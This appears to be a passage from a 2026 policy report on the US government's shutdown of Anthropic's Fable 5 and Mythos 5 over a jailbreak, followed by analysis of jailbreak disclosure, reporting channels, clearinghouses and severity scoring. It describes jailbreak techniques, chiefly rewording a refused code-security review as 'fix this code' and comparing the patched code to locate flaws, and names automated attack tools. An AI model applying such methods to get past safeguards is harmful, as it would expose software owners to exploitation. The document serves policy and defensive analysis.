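In Herrera and Nolan's account, Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak that week and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Other accounts differ. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz from the following week, cites a Financial Times report that Jassy had raised broader worries about leading models. Mowshowitz also has an anonymous source who says the White House asked Amazon to run the tests. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called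 officials.

At 1 pm on Friday 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and left them up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required an individual licence before Anthropic exported either model or released it to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone.

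The administration seems to have intended the worldwide shutdown. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the company couldn't have the model out. "That's the point," Lutnick replied. Peter Swire, a former adviser to two presidents, told Scientific American that the administration had used export law but really wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the model.

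On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### "Fix this code"

Anthropic privately gave the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who thought she was the only outside expert to have read it. Most of the published detail therefore comes from her and Anthropic.

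In her account for Luta Security, the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and added new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

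An attacker could use the same approach on somebody else's software. The model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so comparing the code before and after the repair shows where the flaw was. The attacker would still have to build the exploit.

A person reworded a request and did the later steps by hand. No program proposed and scored candidates, so a control on jailbreak-search tools would not have applied. Programmers type requests like the reworded one every day without trying to evade anything. Moussouris denied that the method bypassed the safeguards, although she told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the researchers had been trying to get around them. Anthropic called it a borderline case.

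### The government's case

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The fullest public account came a day later from David Sacks, a White House adviser, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks thought the refusal conflicted with Anthropic's lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

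An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the jailbreak.

The government had a reasonable worry. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and it relied on safeguards to make Fable 5 safe enough to sell. If a simple change of wording got past those safeguards, officials could fairly ask what else would, even though the first demonstration had turned up nothing important. Mowshowitz, who thinks the order was foolish, compares this to a bear that escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, which should still make its keepers worry about the open cage.

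Some outside experts defended the order or allowed that it might be justified. Writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) found the government's case "persuasive". On this view, a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might reflect a legitimate security concern, or might be misguided or disproportionate. Mowshowitz thought that the White House needs the power to have a model taken offline, and that Anthropic should have complied with the first request while it argued.

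Precaution justifies a short pause while engineers check a finding. This justification weakens as the days pass, because a government that has had time to examine the evidence should be able to explain what it found.

### The case against the order

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. The company said that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers would have to halt essentially all new releases. It wanted a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts", but did not object to government power as such. Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models only days earlier.

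Anthropic had never promised that nobody would jailbreak Fable 5. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work on its safeguards, but they had found others. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in Fable 5's model card that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout, although 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks, had more that worked on it than on Fable 5. 0DIN had 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, compared with 11 for Fable 5 when the shutdown cut its testing short. The Fable 5 count would probably have risen with more time.

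Moussouris opposed any attempt to block the behaviour because, she said, defenders need a model to fix bugs, explain why a fix matters and write tests for it. She also drew on her experience on the American team that renegotiated the Wassenaar controls, whose 2013 wording had inadvertently restricted defensive work. She expected controls on AI models to harm defenders in the same way "while doing nothing to impede attackers". She suggested printing "fix this code" on T-shirts labelled as munitions. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) traces the joke to 1995, when the cryptographer Adam Back printed encryption code on a shirt to mock the export controls of the time.

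Her comparison is convincing about the effects, because both controls restricted defensive work as if it were an attack, but the causes differed. In 2013 the drafters were targeting spyware vendors and covered researchers only because the wording was loose, so better wording could undo some of the damage. Lutnick's letter named two products and was apparently meant to stop all use of them. The claim that the order did nothing to impede attackers is also too strong, since they lost Fable 5 like everyone else. How much they lost depends on whether another model would have worked as well for them.

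About 100 security professionals signed *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Lutnick to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signatories said that they regularly used other models for the same work and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Not all of them favoured regulation, but if it came, they wanted scientific evaluations, a democratic rule-making process and time for companies to fix problems. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon paper, so the letter is good evidence of how defenders use these models but weak evidence of what the researchers found.

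### Did the jailbreak add anything?

The main factual dispute was whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything that other models did not. Anthropic tested this after the shutdown. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in the report. Anthropic also tested eight models on the report's one exploit demonstration, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

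This is strong evidence about the particular flaws in the report. Many of them were already public, and the researchers had planted the others themselves. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. CyberScoop also wrote in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that the capabilities in the report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

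But a task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to separate a strong model from a weak one. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether the same request would lead Fable 5 to reveal a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, which is what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Anthropic later described fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and said its safeguards aim to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. A request to fix unfamiliar code could involve both, because the model may disclose an unknown flaw by repairing it.

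Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that would show whether the jailbreak adds anything to what weaker models can do. It would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the reported technique and others using the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 group does better, the jailbreak adds something. Anthropic's published comparison covered only the flaws in the Amazon report.

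The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had released a carelessly protected model. It does not answer the question about added capability, because a safeguard can be hard to beat in general and still let through one dangerous type of request. This account of CAISI's view also comes from Anthropic, which published it as part of a settlement with the department that CAISI belongs to.

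The evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained. The government's broader fear was that the same gap would give access to Mythos's rarer abilities, which remains possible but unproven.

Nearly everyone who gave an account had something at stake. Anthropic ran the model comparison itself while its best product was off the market and it was preparing to go public. The administration had to justify an unprecedented order against a company it was already fighting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the result. Moussouris reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request and runs a company that sells vulnerability-management services, though she was also criticising the Commerce Department, where she sits on an advisory committee. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning went against its financial interest. That makes the warning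 look sincere, but officials could still have misunderstood how serious the finding was.

### The settlement

Under the settlement, Anthropic added the classifier described in section 4. Its stated block rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in the Amazon report, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier handles other wordings.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The fix therefore withholds almost nothing for flaws like those in the Amazon report, and can make a difference only for flaws that Fable 5 would find and Opus 4.8 would miss.

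The classifier hinders defenders when it blocks harmless requests, and Anthropic didn't say how many more it blocks. In her July article for Luta Security, Moussouris complained that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, so they would have to do their defensive work with the weaker model whenever Fable 5 refused. She also thought every American developer was now under pressure to make its safeguards oversensitive to avoid being the next target.

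Anthropic made several commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help with the testing.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
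- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on the draft severity scale mentioned in section 1. It presented some of these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of joint testing, so not all of them were concessions. Sharing safeguards would be useful whether or not the order was justified, because it lets someone other than the developer check a fix.

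### A licence without a licensing law

One person familiar with the order told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise argued that a developer now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. An administration official nearly confirmed this, telling Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

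Ten days before the control order, the White House issued an executive order with a voluntary testing process for new models. According to Mowshowitz, the process was not due to start until 31 July, so Anthropic could not have completed it before releasing Fable 5 in June.

It was also uncertain whether Commerce had the power it used. It sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment, without public rule-making. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority plausible but unsettled. Export law fits the model's parameters best, since they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them because they only send questions to a server and get answers back.

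Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's position a considerable stretch. The rule on foreign nationals inside the United States applies to a "release" of technology, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. One regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, but the letter restricted foreign nationals from every country. The government might reply that users can extract some of the technology by training a rival model on a large number of answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

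The charge that this was licensing fairly describes what happened to Anthropic for 18 days. It is less clear that a lasting regime resulted, because the letter bound only one company and the commitments that replaced it are voluntary. But a licensing law would at least tell developers what standard they had to meet. Here, officials reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build, and then accepted a classifier that blocks one technique in over 99% of cases. Another company could not tell from this how good its own safeguards would have to be.

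People with different views of regulation objected to this. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, said that restrictions might sometimes be justified, but that Congress should pass a framework with clear rules for testing and approving models. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to act.

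### Controlling the target and controlling the tool

The order did not restrict jailbreak-search tools. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 discussed in section 3, came out four days after the shutdown. The study used HackAgent, an open-source toolkit that directs one model to attack another. Under Lutnick's letter, people could still run HackAgent against any model that remained available.

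Controlling the target model was a fast way to stop its misuse. Anthropic hosted both models, so it could switch them off less than five hours after the letter arrived, but every legitimate user lost access too. Nobody could withdraw HackAgent, PyRIT or an open-weight model this way, because users have their own copies.

| | 2015 draft rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Attack platforms and know-how | Two AI models |
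| Who needed a licence | Any exporter of the listed items | Anthropic |
| Warning | A public draft, with time for comments | A 90-minute ultimatum by telephone |
| Exceptions for defenders | Almost none | None |
| What happened | Never took effect in that form | Took effect at once and lasted 18 days |

Both measures raised problems over nationality. In 2015 Bratus worried about explaining unpublished techniques to foreign graduate students. In 2026 the rule applied to Anthropic's own staff, and Rozenshtein pointed out that it might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Greenberg Traurig advised business customers to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass requests to a controlled model, and to find out which foreign employees could use it.

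A vendor that sells attack software to a few hundred companies would find these checks easier than Anthropic did with hundreds of millions of users. A cloud service that offers red-teaming to anyone with an account would have much the same problem as Anthropic. The publisher of a free download has no list of users to check.

The order was hardest to justify for Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners for defensive work. The reported jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and shutting down Mythos 5 did not fix them. The order had no equivalent of the 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Mowshowitz quotes reports that Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies and that the administration refused. When the government relented, it first approved a list of American organisations, which suggests that officials found it easier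 to approve known users than to decide when a public model was safe enough.

Researchers could point out the faults in the 2015 draft before anyone lost access to a tool, but the United States took more than six years to turn that draft into a working rule. In 2026 the objections came after the shutdown, and the government reversed it within three weeks. An order against one company is much easier to undo than a change to an international control list, but it gives other developers no definition, threshold or exemption to rely on when someone reports the next jailbreak.

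## How much of a jailbreak method should be published, and when?

Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak of Fable 5 privately, and hardly anyone outside the dispute had read their paper when the government acted on it. Security experts therefore had no good way to check whether officials or Anthropic had described the finding correctly. Publishing the full paper would have allowed that check, but it could also have given attackers instructions. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, or builds a tool that finds them, has to decide how much detail to publish and when.

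### From a private report to a working prompt

A finder has roughly five options, from the least open to the most:

- Tell only the developer. The developer can start a repair, and nobody else learns anything.
- Publish the fact that a flaw exists, perhaps with its severity and the effort it took to find. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when the system card for GPT-5.6 disclosed that British government testers had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours.
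- Publish the method without key details. Specialists can follow the idea and plan defences, but they have to redo part of the work to use it.
- Publish the code, so that a user needs much less skill.
- Publish working prompts, which anyone can paste into a chat window.

This scale measures openness, which corresponds only loosely to danger. A developer may be able to block a published prompt within days, but published code can keep producing new prompts.

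The UK AI Security Institute chose the third option in February 2026 for its automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. It showed both companies the results before publishing, and both built defences aimed at the method. The public account explains the general idea and reports the success rates, but leaves out some details of the algorithm, all of the code and the attack text, to limit the spread of the technique. The Institute published because the finding affects everyone who defends an AI system. The release was well judged, because developers don't need the missing details to follow its advice to monitor patterns across many requests.

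FAR.AI published less about its method and more about its targets. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names the two models that broke and gives the cost of breaking each. Naming them puts pressure on their developers and helps customers choose, but it also shows attackers where to start. The risk seems acceptable because the attacks combined public techniques and the developers could copy defences their competitors already used.

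For the MLCommons benchmark of October 2026, Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each of eight models and how far its rate of safe answers fell under attack. Unlike FAR.AI, they did not publish each model's results by type of harm. Their main reason was accuracy. A member organisation had suggested that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, and they could not yet calculate proper ones. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models.

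They treated each release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm it could do. This sometimes favoured publication. Child-safety experts advised that publishing individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons plans to publish them once they are accurate enough.

Maple and colleagues also withheld their prompts because a developer that trains its model on a benchmark's published prompts can raise the model's score without making it safer. They therefore think developers should learn what kind of failure occurred without seeing the test items. Some other benchmark builders put reproducibility first. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, requires researchers to publish their attack prompts when they submit results, so that others can repeat the test.

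Withholding details of a jailbreak method makes a finding harder to check. MLCommons lets approved reviewers see the withheld material, and one of its member organisations has checked how MLCommons implemented the attacks. This is better than asking readers to trust the result, though the member organisation was not a complete outsider.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes an automated attacker that holds conversations of up to ten rounds with a target model. It jailbroke its target in 4 of 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Owiredu-Ashley made the odd choice to withhold the prompts that worked but release the software and the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote them. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the target models' developers, reasoning that the prompts relied on widely known approaches and revealed no new technical flaw.

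The withheld prompts would have gone out of date soonest, and the released model can write more. The model removes one obstacle for an unskilled attacker, since GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in early tests. But withholding it would not have delayed a competent team for long, because it took about ten hours to train on a single graphics processor, mostly from public benchmarks and synthetic examples. In longer trial conversations, it also stopped pursuing its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. Releasing the model was defensible, but the decision not to notify anyone is harder to defend, because a private message would have taken almost no effort and the developers could have used the successful prompts to test their safeguards.

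Pliny the Liberator, a popular pseudonymous jailbreaker, published a prompt that worked on GPT-5.2 but in July 2026 reportedly withheld a jailbreak said to be universal. Withholding it was safer if the claim was true, but left outsiders unable to check. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary from the same summer in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls Pliny's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 "alleged" for much the same reason.

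### How coordinated disclosure works for software

In software security, researchers and vendors handle timing through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor, and both observe an embargo on publication, usually of a few months, while the vendor confirms the flaw and prepares a fix. During the embargo, the finder can still warn other affected companies privately. When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it and the finder publishes the flaw, so customers know why they should install the fix. If the vendor does nothing, the finder can publish anyway when the embargo ends, which gives the vendor a reason to act.

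A coordinator helps when a flaw in a shared component affects hundreds of vendors. The best known is CERT/CC, at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. Since 1988 it has received reports, arranged fixes among the affected vendors and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system. They also call the system a compromise that researchers and vendors reached only after a long struggle.

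Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the flaw, that the finder can work out whom to tell, and that the embargo will end. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far this approach applies to AI safeguards. Jailbreaks of hosted models are easier to handle in one respect, because a fix can reach every user before the details are published. Disclosure is harder when the fix is incomplete, when other developers' models have the same weakness, or when people have already downloaded the model.

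### Slow and partial repairs

If a method is withheld until the flaw is fixed, it may never be published, because attackers may be able to rerun a method like UK AISI's against each improved classifier. This problem may be permanent for every kind of safeguard. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible prompt.

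Individual repairs can still be useful. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon technique in less than three weeks, and a proof that some jailbreak will always exist doesn't show how hard the next one will be to find. But because some jailbreak will always exist, a fix is a matter of degree, and the finder and the developer need to agree on what counts as fixed. The developer might be satisfied with blocking 99% of attempts that use the reported wording, even though the finder may be able to get past the block with new wording the same afternoon.

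A fixed deadline avoids disputes over when to publish. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted on 27 August 2026, the nonprofit AI evaluator Transluce promises affected developers advance notice of serious flaws. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw.

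The policy shows that jailbreaks fit the software model awkwardly. Transluce defines a "security vulnerability" as a flaw with a specific, feasible technical fix, and lists universal jailbreaks among the examples. But a universal jailbreak with no feasible fix doesn't meet that definition. If Transluce classed it as a "behavioral flaw" instead, the 60-day rule would not apply, and Transluce would decide case by case whether to warn the developer first. Under the policy's exceptions, Transluce can still withhold details whose release would do more harm than good.

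The deadline and the amount of detail are separate decisions. After 60 days, a researcher could announce that a model has an unrepaired weakness and describe its general nature, but withhold the prompt. Customers would then know about the risk, and the developer could no longer hide it. This seems the best default when a repair is still partial.

### Several developers, and copies nobody can repair

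The accidental jailbreak of 2025 described in section 4 worked without adjustment on three of the four leading models on which its finder first tested it. A finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers either report nothing or tell a single developer and overlook the other affected firms.

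Telling every affected developer creates a timing problem, because some will fix the weakness sooner than others. Suppose three developers have the same weakness, and one fixes it in a week, one in two months and one never replies. Publishing after a week would expose the customers of the slower two, but waiting for the third would let the least responsive company control what everyone else may know. A common deadline works better than waiting for the last repair, as long as the finder still withholds anything an attacker could copy directly. Transluce reserves the right to warn other developers that may be affected, and the platforms that host their models.

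The researcher who accidentally found a jailbreak in 2025 followed roughly this course. Starting that September, the researcher contacted the developers that had a way to receive reports, and later published results for 23 models. The public version describes the prompt's ingredients only in general terms, and numbers them instead of naming them when comparing how much each contributed. Developers and government institutes can request a fuller private report.

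With open-weight models, no patch arrives to end an embargo, because downloaded copies stay unrepaired. Following the software procedure would then mean either waiting forever or publishing immediately, and neither is right in every case. Transluce treats the impossibility of a patch as a reason to withhold details that would mainly help malicious users. This makes sense for a new technique against a capable, fairly robust open model, but it makes little difference for a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which old public jailbreaks already work on.

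Some techniques that work on open models also work on hosted ones, so whoever finds an attack should try it on the leading hosted models before publishing it, and warn the models' developers if it works.

### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak may not be able to report it to the developer before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the reporting channels in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. The table summarises the survey's findings.

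| Developer | Type of jailbreak | Channel | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber, on Fable 5 | Open to anyone, through HackerOne | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; the finder may publish after agreeing the timing, and may tell other developers |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Bounty programme for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
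| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Bounty programme for accepted applicants | Confidentiality covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Any | Feedback button or legal-complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Any | Safety email address | An automatic reply to one serious report |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted answers about building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI may have acted without replying, but someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing can't tell whether a fix is under way, and so can't judge when it is safe to publish.

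Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both are partly right, because a developer can often stop a particular technique quickly, but making a model robust in general is slow. Slow repairs are a reason for a long embargo on publication, and Google would still need to know about the jailbreak in the meantime. Its feedback button has no place to describe a method, and nobody confirms receipt.

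A developer has good reason to stop participants in a bounty programme from posting an unrepaired jailbreak, but the confidentiality agreements go much further. Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Neither company's terms make clear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, so the agreements can prevent a warning that would protect that developer's users.

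Finders who dislike these terms can post their jailbreaks on social media, and many do. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News complained that it silenced participants and gave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject was a personal interest but that signing was "a lot to ask". A few comments are weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away. But Anthropic has acknowledged a related danger, that a finder without a legitimate and well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on a black market.

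Developers also decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this tempts developers to play findings down, since a company that advertises how well its models withstand testing embarrasses itself by confirming a universal jailbreak. They add that a written record of a known danger might later help people suing the company, which would be a reason not to answer reports at all. Both incentives are plausible, but the two writers offer no case in which either demonstrably changed a decision.

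Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks professionally and would gain from better terms, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI. The contract terms they quote don't depend on their judgement, though. Gleave's position makes one complaint more telling, because even with personal contacts at the companies, FAR.AI finds that they dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables and give no guarantee of acting.

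The contrast between Anthropic's two programmes suggests that developers could do better with little downside. Anthropic opened its cyber channel after the Fable 5 shutdown, when it badly needed to show that it took such reports seriously. Biological jailbreaks may justify tighter handling of prompts and answers, because the worst outcomes are worse, but they don't obviously justify never disclosing that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic has fixed it.

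### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements right away. Someone who found a jailbreak would have to keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time. They also want programmes that run all year, published grading criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. A developer would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include the decision.

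In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would handle a jailbreak from the first report to publication:

- It would check who the submitters are and accept reports throughout the year.
- It would grade every jailbreak by one set of criteria, with help from outside specialists.
- It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.
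- Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that the developers supply, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long repairs take.

Longpre and Appel announced a similar plan in March 2025, in a paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy. They called the organisation a Disclosure Coordination Center and designed a standard report form so that a finder could describe a flaw once and send it to everyone concerned. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that passes reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. This avoids building a new institution, but the project is at an early stage and CERT/CC can't make a developer respond.

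CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency run the central collection of reports mentioned in section 4 and authorise publication in a way that limits the security risk. Unlike a university project, government testers can handle classified questions about what a jailbreak makes possible. Yet researchers may hesitate to report to officials whose colleagues shut down a model over a jailbreak in June, and developers may hesitate even more to help them. Officials might also delay publication for reasons unrelated to safety.

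An independent clearinghouse would avoid some of that suspicion, but it would hold a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks for the strongest models, which a hostile state would want to steal. It could reduce this danger by deleting working prompts once the affected developers had confirmed receipt, and keeping only descriptions and test results. It would also depend on funding from the companies it grades. It would still be better than the present arrangement, in which someone may need five separate contacts and a lawyer to report one jailbreak prompt. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share information about model vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse could give outsiders a way into that exchange.

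### Grading severity

Every one of these schemes needs some way to decide which jailbreaks are serious. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
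- Breadth is how many different targets or attack tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may raise this level but not lower it, for instance if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

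Capability gain changes over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, described in section 4, a finding that would have been serious in December 2021 scores zero today. Each score therefore needs a date. Waiting can also make publication safer, even if nobody repairs anything, because weaker public models gain the same capabilities.

Adding the scores can produce odd results. Capability gain has a maximum of 4. Suppose the other three axes do too, and all four count equally. A well-known trick that gives attackers slight help with many tasks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret technique that gives experts major help with one kind of attack might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Assessors could raise the second jailbreak's level, but the floor rule would stop them from lowering the first's. The rule prevents developers from arguing for a lower score, which is valuable when they grade themselves.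 But it also makes exaggerated scores permanent, and after June 2026 companies know what an alarmed government can do. Multiplying capability gain by the other factors would avoid some of these problems, because a small gain would then keep the total small.

The draft also counts publication toward a jailbreak's severity. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is already public, so a finder who posts a prompt raises its severity. This is reasonable as a description of risk, but two assessors can assign different severity levels to the same jailbreak if only one assumes it will stay secret.

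CNAS proposed its own four axes four days before Anthropic announced its draft. They overlap with Anthropic's but are not identical.

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does it give an attacker? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How hard is it to put to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
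| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it hold up over long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth ranges from a single exchange, through longer conversations, to extended work by an AI agent. It deserves a separate axis because an attack on a company's network may take hundreds of steps, and a jailbreak that fails after the first answer is of little use for that. CNAS asks officials to match their response to the whole assessment, without adding the axes into a single number. The options range from repairing the one jailbreak to cutting off public access.

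The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 scale, which Ferreira reported, uses three factors that closely resemble factors in Anthropic's draft: capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. So the industry seems to be settling on similar criteria. A body that represents several developers is a better owner for a scale than one company, but its members would still be writing the rules for grading their own products.

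Resilient Cyber cites the history of CVSS, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades, as a warning. A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be, regardless of whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine matters. Organisations still used the scores to decide what to repair first, and the US government required its agencies to do so for years before adopting a method that considers circumstances. The same jailbreak is a far smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems, and a single score for the technique can't reflect that difference. The newsletter would prefer the scoring work to move to a neutral body such as OWASP, a software-security nonprofit developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Its writer is a founding member of that project, but the case for neutral ownership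 doesn't depend on choosing OWASP.

### Scoring a search tool

All of these scales grade one jailbreak at a time. FAR.AI's toolkit shows what happens when someone applies Anthropic's draft to a tool.

A single universal cyber jailbreak that the toolkit found for Grok 4.5 has high breadth. Its discoverability is low as long as FAR.AI keeps that combination private. Its capability gain depends on what Grok 4.5 can do that a freely available model cannot. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives equally good help, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is merely informational.

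The toolkit as a whole has no such score. It found nothing against Claude Fable 5, so there is nothing to grade. It found 448 universal jailbreaks among 1,500 attempts against Grok 4.5, and an assessor could grade each of them without learning how many more there are. If a much more capable model came out with Grok's safeguards, the toolkit would immediately become far more dangerous without any change to its code.

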